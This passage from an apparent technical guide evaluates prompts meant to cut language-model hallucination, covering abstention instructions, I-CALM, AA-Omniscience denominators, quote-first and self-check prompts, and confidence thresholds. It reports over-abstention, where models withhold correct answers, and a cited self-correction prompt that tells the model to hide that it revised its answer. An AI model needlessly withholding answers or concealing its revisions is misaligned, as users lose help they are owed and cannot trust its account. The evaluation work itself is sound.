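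Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved *J* by 28.7% over the strongest alternative at equal coverage. That figure is the average of an 8% loss on GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain on Gemini and a 78% gain on Llama. There is also some doubt about which OpenAI model they tested, because their appendix lists GPT-5 mini under the identifier "gpt-5.5".

On Gemini, users would hardly notice any difference between I-CALM and the plain instruction. Per 1,000 questions, they would see 479 right answers and 227 wrong ones with I-CALM, and 475 and 229 with the plain instruction. *J* is much higher for I-CALM (0.380 against 0.306) because only about 66 of the withheld guesses were right, compared with 93 under the plain instruction. The total number of right answers, shown or withheld, was also lower with I-CALM, at 545 compared with about 568 on the same questions. Better targeting of which guesses to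 withhold could raise *J*, but it should not change this total, so I-CALM seems to have made some of the guesses worse.

When a model abstains and then guesses wrong, the abstention counts as a caught error, in the instruction's favor. Tests of single principles on GPT-5 mini show how large this effect can be: adding only the principle against assumptions without evidence raised the error rate across all answers and guesses from 55.5% to 61.4%. A tester can avoid this problem by taking the questions the model answered correctly without the instruction and counting how many it still answers correctly with it. By this standard, Llama kept at most 71% of its correct answers under I-CALM, compared with 80.5% in the table. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar method, collecting forced answers in a separate first round.

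### Which parts of I-CALM matter

Zong and colleagues removed the three additions one at a time, again with GPT-5 mini on PopQA:

| Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without the scoring rule | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without the confidence score | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Without the scoring rule or the principles, GPT-5 mini answered more questions and made more errors. Removing the request for a confidence score had the opposite effect, and the model abstained on three-quarters of the questions. Having to give a confidence score apparently keeps it from defaulting to "I don't know."

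The principles made GPT-5 mini more reluctant to answer but no better at picking out its errors, much as Gupta and Tanwisuth found for safety prompts. With the principles, the model caught 63.6% of its errors, up from 48.1%, and kept 80.8% of its correct answers, down from 90.0%. Its d′ is about 1.2 in both cases, so these rates don't support the researchers' interpretation of the higher *J* as better targeting of errors. Llama's d′ does change, from about 1.3 under I-CALM to 0.7 with the confidence cutoff, and that gap looks too large to come from worse guesses alone.

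I-CALM had a higher *J* than two reduced versions of itself in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. One reduced version omitted the principles, and the other omitted both the principles and the reward for abstaining. This is good evidence that the additions change behavior in a consistent direction. It doesn't show that I-CALM would beat a confidence cutoff in those settings, because the comparison didn't include one.

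### How the denominator changes the verdict

A "hallucination rate" can mean wrong answers divided by any of several totals. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses an unusual one. In its test of factual knowledge, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a grading model sorts replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The rate is then

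hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. The rate therefore shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, and says nothing about how often its answers are wrong. Applied to GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, the three common denominators give very different figures:

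| Prompt | Wrong ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ answers given | Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 51.7% | 53.3% | 94.5% |
| "I don't know" | 6.4% | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| I-CALM | 20.0% | 35.5% | 31.5% |

The plain instruction nearly eliminated hallucination as measured in the last column, but the middle column shows that more than one in five answers were still wrong. The middle column is the one that matters to someone reading an answer.

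Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate also falls when a model withholds correct answers. Suppose a model gives 600 right answers and 200 wrong ones and abstains 200 times, for a rate of 50%. If an instruction makes it abstain on 200 of the questions it had answered correctly, the rate drops to 33%, although users still see the same 200 wrong answers and lose a third of the right ones.

This affects comparisons between real models. In the original 2025 results, the hallucination rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. Excluding partially correct replies, about 58% of Haiku's answers and about 56% of GPT-5's were wrong.

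Figures from autumn 2026 show the same problem at both ends of the scale. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, although only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests fewer than 2 billion parameters, is third at 8%. Another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, was first with 1% in an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking that autumn. Models that small presumably know few of the answers, and can reach such rates only by abstaining on most questions.

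A fall in the hallucination rate is more convincing when accuracy doesn't fall with it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The newer model can't have achieved this just by withholding correct answers. However, this comparison is between two models under the same prompt, so it doesn't show how an added instruction would affect either one.

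OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, about a twelfth of the figure from Artificial Analysis. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed the number to 2% within hours of the launch and then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's technical document hardly described the test and didn't give the number of questions. Without the questions and the denominator, nobody outside OpenAI can explain why its figure differs from Artificial Analysis's.

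Combining right and wrong answers in one score still requires someone to decide how heavily to penalize an error. The net score penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one and gives nothing for abstaining. Jackson and colleagues point out that under this rule, a model that declined every question would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested. By the same rule, GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA come to 16.2 with the plain instruction and 16.4 with I-CALM, which is practically a tie.

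I-CALM scores higher than the plain instruction on *J*, but lower under its own scoring rule. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini earned 4,823 points over the 14,267 questions. Its answers under the plain instruction would have earned roughly 6,400, and always saying "I don't know" would have earned 5,707. A deployer who values outcomes as that rule does should therefore prefer the plain instruction. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes accuracy and hallucination rate as separate components of the firm's overall index, with accuracy given twice the weight.

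### How a test can mislead

Testers who look only at accuracy will reject almost any instruction that encourages abstention. GPT-5 mini answered 45% of all PopQA questions correctly with no added instruction and 23% with the plain instruction.

Automated graders can distort the comparison by misreading abstentions. In *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), software sorted long replies into abstentions, replies that fit the subject and replies that didn't, and agreed with human judgment 79% of the time. Even far fewer grading mistakes can matter, because an instruction to admit ignorance produces so many abstentions. If a grader took 5% of GPT-5 mini's 710 abstentions with the instruction for wrong answers, the error rate among answers would appear to be 31% instead of 22%. The run without the instruction had only about 30 abstentions, so its figures would hardly change, and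 the instruction would look less effective than it was.

Hedged guesses cause the opposite error. Artificial Analysis gives its grading model an example in which a model claims not to know who devised a philosophical thought experiment, then offers two possible names. The grader is told to count this reply as "not attempted". An instruction that only taught a model to put "I'm not certain, but" before its guesses could therefore lower the measured hallucination rate without changing the guesses. Loose rules for matching answers can also let wrong answers pass. In a preliminary experiment, Zong and colleagues accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was part of it, which would let "York" pass for "New York City". Before relying on any grader, a tester should read a sample of replies from both runs, especially those marked as abstentions.

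A result from one wording may not hold for others, as Kumaran and colleagues' paraphrases showed, and even seemingly trivial changes can matter. Multiplying all of I-CALM's points by the same number doesn't change the best strategy, but GPT-5 mini's coverage was 56.4% with the original points, 50.9% after multiplying by 100, and 58.3% after multiplying by 1,000. The error rate among answers ranged from 34.6% to 36.7% across four such scalings. The usual margin of error, about one point here, accounts only for the choice of questions, not for changes like these. The differences of less than a point between the methods on Gemini mini are therefore too small to be meaningful.

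The choice of questions can change the conclusion. I-CALM looked useful on PopQA, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a much harder set, it barely changed the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong, which was 87.3% without an instruction and 87.1% with I-CALM. The model still answered 73.6% of the questions with I-CALM, more than on PopQA. The form of a question matters too. In *PhantomBench*, models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what an invented concept means, but in 16.2% when asked whether it exists. Customers rarely ask whether a thing exists before they ask about it, so a test made up of questions about existence would make a product look safer than it is.

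Finally, a product may use a different prompt from the one tested. I-CALM's test prompt includes a line telling the model to add a best guess in the same reply whenever it says "I don't know". A model may abstain more readily when it can still give its answer, and nobody has shown that coverage stays the same once a deployer removes that line. Zong and colleagues also ran GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, which a product might not do. OpenAI acknowledges that it obtains its published scores under the best possible conditions and that the models in ChatGPT may differ slightly.

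Published benchmarks may also include an instruction meant to reduce hallucination. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes instructions to give only the answer and to make clear when the model doesn't know it, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The published rates already reflect that instruction, so a deployer can't use them as the baseline for a prompt without one.

Hollis Audio should run its test on the assembled prompt, with the search, the rewriting step and every other instruction in place. Sending customers' questions straight to the model would miss errors that the rewriting step introduces, such as dropping the mention of crackling.

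## Telling the model to admit ignorance, keep to its sources or check its draft

Most prompts meant to reduce hallucination use one or more of five instructions. The wording varies, but typical versions look like this:

| Instruction | Typical wording | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on invention | Do not hallucinate. | Recognize a false statement before writing it |
| Permission to abstain | If you are unsure, say "I don't know". | Judge how likely its answer is to be right |
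| Documents only | Use only the documents below, not your general knowledge. | Judge whether the documents contain the answer |
| Quotes first | Copy out the relevant passages, then answer from them. | Find the right passages and copy them exactly |
| Check of the draft | Find a supporting quote for each claim, and delete claims that have none. | Compare each claim with the source |

As of October 2025, Anthropic recommended all of these except the first in its guide for developers building on Claude. One sample prompt has the model advise on a company takeover and lets it reply, "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this." Anthropic writes that such permission "can drastically reduce false information", but it gives no figures and warns that its techniques don't eliminate hallucination.

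### "Do not hallucinate"

Apple's line specifies a result but not how to achieve it. A model could comply by abstaining, hedging or leaving out details, and the line doesn't help it spot false statements. Kumaran and colleagues' results for Gemma suggest that the instruction probably won't prevent wrong answers that the model is confident about.

Researchers have mostly tested more specific wordings. *HACK* (2025), a study of errors on questions whose answers a model has stored, uses a prompt with the line "Do not speculate or include information you're unsure about." The prompt was one of several settings designed to draw out such errors, along with typing mistakes and a rambling, hesitant user. This suggests that the researchers didn't expect the line to prevent mistakes. But the settings weren't designed to compare error rates with and without the line, so it may still help a little.

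A deployer who puts "Do not hallucinate" in a prompt should therefore treat the instruction as untested. An instruction that names an action is at least easier to test, because a tester can see whether the model took it.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Permission to abstain gives the model an alternative to guessing. An undated project, *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, tested a mild version on nine open models, using 247 obscure questions from random Wikipedia pages. One system prompt specified only the answer format. The other added an instruction to leave the answer blank when uncertain. Under the second prompt, expressions of doubt replaced 17.4% of the first prompt's wrong answers and 9.5% of its right ones.

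The added sentence removed wrong answers at nearly twice the rate it removed right ones, but it changed little overall. If a model started with 500 wrong and 500 right answers, it would lose 87 wrong and about 48 right ones, and the error rate among the remaining answers would fall only from 50% to about 48%. Discrimination (d′) is about 0.4, compared with about 1.1 for GPT-5 mini under the plain "I don't know" instruction that Zong and colleagues tested. The lower figure is rough because it pools nine models that behaved differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed no sign of losing wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, while Llama-405B and Qwen-72B showed the largest differences.

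A firmer instruction can make a model withhold too many correct answers, as it did with GPT-5 mini, which withheld more than half of them. No wording reliably prevents both guessing and excessive withholding on every model. Permission to admit ignorance also doesn't help when the model has high confidence in a wrong answer.

### Naming the situations that call for abstention

A model may need to abstain even when it knows the subject well. In one example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025), a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false assumption, have no known answer or depend on events after the model's training. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions and mixes in answerable ones.

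All but two of the 20 models tested are from before 2025, so the scores are out of date. Qwen2.5 32B did best, abstaining on 71% of the questions that called for it, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered the abstention rate from 66% to 46% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 71% to 43% for Qwen2.5 32B.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly describes reasoning models that detect internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. An instruction to admit ignorance could help in these cases, because the model has already detected the problem.

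Kirichenko and colleagues then wrote a system prompt that tells the model when to abstain. The model should say "I don't know" instead of guessing if there is too little evidence for a definite answer, and ask for clarification if the question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. The prompt increased appropriate abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, though the researchers show the size of the gain only in charts. They saw no significant loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

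However, precision can stay the same while over-abstention increases. Suppose a test has 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable questions, and a prompt raises appropriate abstentions from 600 to 900 and needless ones from 30 to 45. Precision stays at 95%, although 50% more answerable questions now go unanswered because the model abstains.

The grading also has a weakness. A small Llama model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. But its instructions included the label showing whether abstention was appropriate, which could have biased it in the tested model's favor on borderline replies.

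The system prompt also covers other topics, from the model's knowledge cutoff to stereotyping, so nobody can credit the gain to a particular sentence. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as models' inability to reason about uncertainty.

False premises are among the harder cases. With no special prompt, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 79% of questions with no known answer but on only 53% of those with a false premise. Newer models still have trouble with the coding equivalent, a request for something that can't be done. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), at least 16 of 17 models failed on 33 of 270 such requests, and all 17 failed on 11 of those. Stronger models hedged more often. Two reasoning models from MiniMax sometimes reached their output limit of 16,384 tokens without answering. Testers should count these empty replies separately because they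 are neither answers nor useful abstentions.

### Warning the model about false details

A deployer can also warn the model that the user's information may be wrong. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. They wrote 300 medical queries, each containing one invented item, such as a "serum neurostatin" test or a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). The models received the cases first without guidance, then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate (Mount Sinai, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*).

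Without the caution, the models often explained the invented item as if it were real. Medical Economics (2025) reported error rates of 50% to 82.7% across six models. The caution cut the error rate of GPT-4o, the best of them, from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai said the caution cut errors "nearly in half" overall, a smaller reduction than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its figures are out of date, but there is a newer test.

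In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-5. It accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had, but a cautionary prompt cut this to 7.67%. If the two cautions were similar, the warning reduced errors much more in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, which suggests that a model's error rate without an instruction doesn't reliably predict how much the instruction will help.

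These are the largest effects of any single sentence discussed so far, but the test was one-sided because every case contained an invented item. A hospital that wants to use such a warning should add cases with rare but real terms and count how often the model wrongly disputes them.

The warning may also need to cover more than the user's message. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study of nine models that used more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or in health discussions on social media. If a product retrieves such notes, a caution about "what the user tells you" does not cover them.

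### When medical information is missing

A medical question can contain no false details and still omit a fact needed to answer it. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed all information about the patient from questions in one AbstentionBench dataset, the rate of appropriate abstention fell almost to zero.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of missing information from the effect of permission to abstain. It used four versions of each multiple-choice question from a US licensing exam collection and a clinical question bank: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without key details that another model had picked out, and one with both changes.

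The study measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's probabilities to build a set of options meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. The set may have only one option when the model is confident, and it grows as the model becomes less sure. Adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets far more than removing the key details did. Some of that increase may come simply from having one more option that could enter the set. Still, the result is a concern, because an instruction to abstain is useful only if the model abstains because information is missing.

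Abstention generally rose most when the researchers both removed details and offered the option to abstain. Even so, highly accurate models often failed to abstain. Worked examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and larger models made little difference.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested cautionary notes of increasing strength on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The mildest was "Note: Some clinical details may be incomplete." The strongest warned that the information might not be enough to diagnose with certainty and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. The notes hardly changed accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%. Of the five models tested, only GPT-5 stated confidence that matched its accuracy reasonably well.

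The researchers added the notes without removing anything from the questions, so the warnings were false and stable accuracy is not a failure. The models also had no option to abstain. The result shows that a vague caution has little effect on which answer a model chooses, which would be worrying if the caution were correct.

In a second experiment, the same team replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models kept choosing one of the remaining wrong options with high confidence, while others abstained much more readily. The test is slightly unfair to a capable model because the question still contained all the patient's details. A model that worked out the right diagnosis would not find it among the options, and "insufficient information" would also be untrue. "None of these" would have been a better replacement.

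Both teams used multiple-choice questions, which can make a model look more capable than it is. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models and found that forced-choice accuracy overstated their competence compared with open questions on the same material. People who consult a chatbot don't give it a list of options, let alone one that includes "insufficient information".

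A deployer who knows which details matter can name them in the prompt. The prompt for the dog owner's chatbot could include "Never state a dose unless the user has given the animal's weight; ask for it." This instruction is narrower than anything these studies tested, but it means the model doesn't have to work out that something is missing. It fails when the answer depends on a detail the deployer didn't think of.

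### Answering only from the supplied documents

A model told to keep to the documents only has to judge whether they contain a fact, not whether the fact is true. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, Hintsanen tested a similar instruction, a system prompt that told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The study compared the instruction alone, external software that could block an answer, and the two combined.

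The check gives each answer a score for lack of support:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

*A* is the share of three sampled answers that agree with each other. *P* measures how much the answer stays the same when the software rephrases the question. *C* is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the documents. The software blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55, but no term in the formula measures whether the answer is true.

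Hintsanen used three OpenAI models from before 2025, so these results are history as well. There were ten questions for each of five situations. For GPT-4o-mini, the number of mistakes out of ten was:

| Situation | Mistake | No instruction | Instruction | Check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents contain the answer | Abstained | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No documents, or none with the answer | Answered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
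| Two documents contradict each other | Answered | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Documents on the subject lack the answer | Answered | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| User demands a confident answer to an unanswerable question | Answered | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The check did worst on contradictory documents. The model used the same one of the two sources in every sample, so its answers were consistent and shared words with the documents. Even the lowest values recorded for such answers (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give a score of 0.54, just under the limit. The instruction worked here because it had the model assess whether the evidence was good enough, which agreement between samples doesn't measure.

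The results on the 50 questions give little support to Hintsanen's conclusion that effective control benefits from both mechanisms. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, combining them produced the same totals as the instruction alone. On the older GPT-3.5-turbo, the combination reduced the number of questions with hallucinations from three to two.

The check helped more in the stress test, which asked 100 questions with no documents. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 with the instruction alone, and on all 100 once the check was added. But the test's design favored the check, because *C* is zero when there are no documents, so an answer can pass only if the other two signals add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. The test also counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one from the model's memory.

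In the same test, the measured abstention rate without any instruction was 0% for all three models. That figure means little, because only replies beginning with "abstain" counted, and a model is unlikely to begin that way unless told to. The fair comparison is between the instruction alone and the instruction combined with a check, and it suggests that a check is worth adding when a model follows instructions poorly.

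Partly relevant documents are the usual risk for an instruction like this. GPT-4o-mini answered three of ten questions when its documents covered the subject but lacked the answer, and one of ten when they were empty or irrelevant. The numbers are too small to prove a difference, but one is plausible, because a page about returns looks like the right place for any question about returns, even if it covers only unused goods. A deployer can test for this by taking real questions, deleting the page that answers each one and leaving the related pages in place.

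*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that a model instructed to say "I don't know" may fail to answer even when its documents contain enough information. It recommends measuring these non-answers separately from replies to questions about invented things, such as a software flaw with a catalog number from the year 2037.

Supplying documents seems to help in itself. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025 and report 30% to 50% fewer hallucinations with retrieval. Those figures are for systems that fetch documents, not for an instruction to keep to them. Basu and Huynh did not pool the results because the studies measured hallucination too differently, and they rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality. According to one study in the review, an accurate answer built on retrieved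 text can still reinforce a patient's misconception.

### Quoting before answering

For documents of more than about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic suggests having the model first extract word-for-word quotes and then work only from those. In its sample prompt, the model reviews a privacy policy by numbering the quotes and referring to them by number, and writes "No relevant quotes found" if there are none.

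Having the model copy the relevant words into its reply probably helps because they are then no longer buried in a long document. Anthropic doesn't publish a measurement of the effect. Copying also lets ordinary software search the document for each quote and reject any that the model altered or made up, without needing a second language model.

A model can quote a source exactly and still choose the wrong passage. At Hollis Audio, it could correctly copy "we accept unused items within 30 days of delivery" and tell the owner of broken headphones that the return period is over, even though the next sentence on the page, "For faulty items, see Repairs", is the one that applies. It can also quote one document and ignore another that contradicts it. A deployer can reduce this risk by asking the model for exceptions and contradictory passages too, but a model that missed an exception the first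 time may miss it again.

Quoting first also makes replies longer, and it only suits questions whose answers are in a text. If the answer has to be worked out from several pages, no single quote will contain it, and a model strictly told to rely on quotes may needlessly reply "No relevant quotes found".

### Checking the draft

In Anthropic's version of a draft check, the model writes a press release from a set of product documents, then searches those documents for a quote to support each claim. The documents serve as outside evidence for the check. If the model can't find a quote, it deletes the claim and leaves empty brackets to show an editor where something is missing.

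Many products only ask the model to reread its answer and correct any mistakes, with no source to check it against. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a typical sequence, in which a model answers, a critique of the answer follows, and a final prompt tells the model to write a new solution, fixing any errors the critique found and keeping its original logic if there were none. The final prompt also forbids the model to mention that it is correcting a mistake, so a user who saw only the final answer wouldn't know the answer had changed.

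Recent work is mostly discouraging about asking a model to check its own draft. The literature review in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* describes self-correction as limited without outside feedback. It cites a 2026 study by Li, who split self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Li found that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper.

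A weak model can fix a larger share of its errors than a strong one and still end up with more of them. Suppose a weak model makes 400 errors in 1,000 answers and fixes a quarter of them, while a strong one makes 100 and fixes a tenth. The weak model would be left with 300 errors and the strong one with 90. But a deployer who saw self-checking work well on an older model shouldn't expect the same benefit after upgrading.

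Self-checking can also spoil correct answers. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the check fixes and *b* the share of right answers that it ruins, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × f − a × b

Suppose the check fixes 20% of errors. If the first answers are 60% accurate, the check raises overall accuracy as long as it ruins fewer than about 13% of the right answers. At 90% accuracy the limit is about 2%, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to ruin. A tester therefore needs to compare each first answer with its revision and count both the errors fixed and the right answers ruined.

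Basu and Huynh's review is more favorable, reporting that self-reflection reduced hallucinations in healthcare by 20% to 35%. But it groups self-reflection with verification frameworks, and combined approaches such as retrieval plus verification generally did better than single methods. The review therefore doesn't contradict the doubts about having a model check its draft without evidence.

Asking the model to explain a mistake is no substitute for evidence either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared models' explanations of their own errors with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the explanations do not always match those measurements. An explanation may sound insightful without showing why the model went wrong or whether it will do so again.

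Anthropic also suggests running the same prompt several times and comparing the answers, since inconsistencies may point to hallucination. The first signal in Hintsanen's check uses the same idea. Both can miss errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Even a check against documents covers only the claims in the draft, so it can't find an omission. "Our return period is 30 days" passes because a quote on the Hollis Audio page supports it, although the customer with the crackling headphones needed to hear about repairs. The check can also delete a true statement that has no supporting quote, which is right for a press release but annoying for a customer who needs the information.

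## Stating a confidence threshold or a penalty for errors

The instruction "If you are unsure, say 'I don't know'" doesn't specify how unsure the model has to be. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity. They propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt so that the model can weigh a possible error against the value of answering. They call this an open rubric and designed it for benchmarks. Users rarely state such a threshold themselves, but a deployer can put the same wording in a system prompt.

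### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p × (1 + L) − L

Answering beats abstaining when this number is above zero, which means

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of *L* = 3, the threshold is 75%. At that threshold, the model gets three answers right for every one it gets wrong, so the points cancel out. The penalty that matches a threshold *t* is *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

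| Points lost for an error | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Rewarding abstention leads to the same threshold. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one 0, and abstaining *t* points. The expected score for answering is then *p*, so answering is better than abstaining when *p* is above *t*. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns this rule into the earlier one without changing which choice is better. With *t* = 0.75, the scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 for right, abstaining and wrong become 1, 0 and −3.

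Kalai and colleagues used the version that rewards abstaining because they find it easier to understand. At a 75% threshold, they tell the model to "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and that abstaining earns 75% credit. Equivalent rules may still affect a model differently. Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had a far larger effect than the penalty for errors on how often models answered.

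If a prompt states both a confidence threshold and a penalty for errors, the two must match. The independent researcher Dongsun Moon notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the 2025 preprint of Kalai and colleagues' paper paired a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

The threshold is a minimum for each answer, so a model that followed a 75% threshold with accurate probabilities would be right more than 75% of the time when it answered. Its average score per question is

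score = coverage × (accuracy among answers − t) / (1 − t)

A score below zero therefore means that the product's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the threshold. A product that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher under the deployer's rule.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each question alone and then with the rule at thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they don't, the system abstains.

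With a penalty of 1, the average scores per question were:

| Model | Question alone | Rule stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised all four models' scores. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gained the most, because without the rule they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. But the consistency check alone did about as well as the rule on Grok 4 and Claude, and better on the other two. The check requires three model calls per question instead of one.

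Permission to abstain could explain much of the gain, since the bare question mentioned neither points nor abstention. The gain therefore doesn't show that the models used the number in the rule, though the number probably had some effect, since they abstained more at higher thresholds. Still, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were right. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a model with accurate confidence could get the same result if it ignored the threshold.

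The rule had a large effect at a threshold of zero, where the prompt includes an instruction never to abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained on 63.2% of questions when given only the question, and on 1.5% with this instruction. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, while its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so most of the abstentions had prevented wrong answers. The instruction also put GPT-5 mini slightly ahead of o4-mini on accuracy, because it no longer lost accuracy by abstaining.

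### What a model needs to follow a threshold

Moon lists three requirements for a model to follow a stated threshold in a useful way. The model must be able to abstain, it must compare the threshold with a probability of being right, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability for its own answer and act on it. An instruction that only names "I abstain" as a reply meets just the first requirement, but it can still raise the abstention rate enough that the model appears to be following the threshold.

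Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. They came from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each checkpoint answered 500 short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without one more line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

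| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious.

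The higher threshold didn't raise abstention even without the line, when abstention was well below the 93% reached with it and had plenty of room to rise. Four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

An abstention rate that stays the same across thresholds can also be correct. A model that gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain on nearly every question at all three thresholds. With the line, the final OLMo 3 checkpoint abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, as if it gave each of those answers less than a 50% chance. When Moon had it answer them anyway, it got 32% right. Abstaining was therefore reasonable on average, but the checkpoint didn't separate the answers that were likely enough to be right from the rest. Across the 12 checkpoints, better probability estimates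 would have justified answering 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold.

Without the line, some decisions contradicted each other. A model that declines a question at a 75% threshold shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless the stated threshold changes its confidence in its answer. On average, the checkpoints made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of the questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40%.

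The wording of the rule mattered more than the threshold. Two paraphrases of the same 75% threshold led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. An instruction to say "I don't know" when the model doesn't know the answer, with no threshold, led to 55%. A deployer who changes both the wording and the threshold therefore can't tell which one changed the model's behavior.

To test whether the models could apply a threshold at all, Moon showed each one its own earlier answer, the rule, and the probability that the answer was right. For example, a model should give an answer that has an 80% chance of being right if the threshold is 50%, but withhold it if the threshold is 90%.

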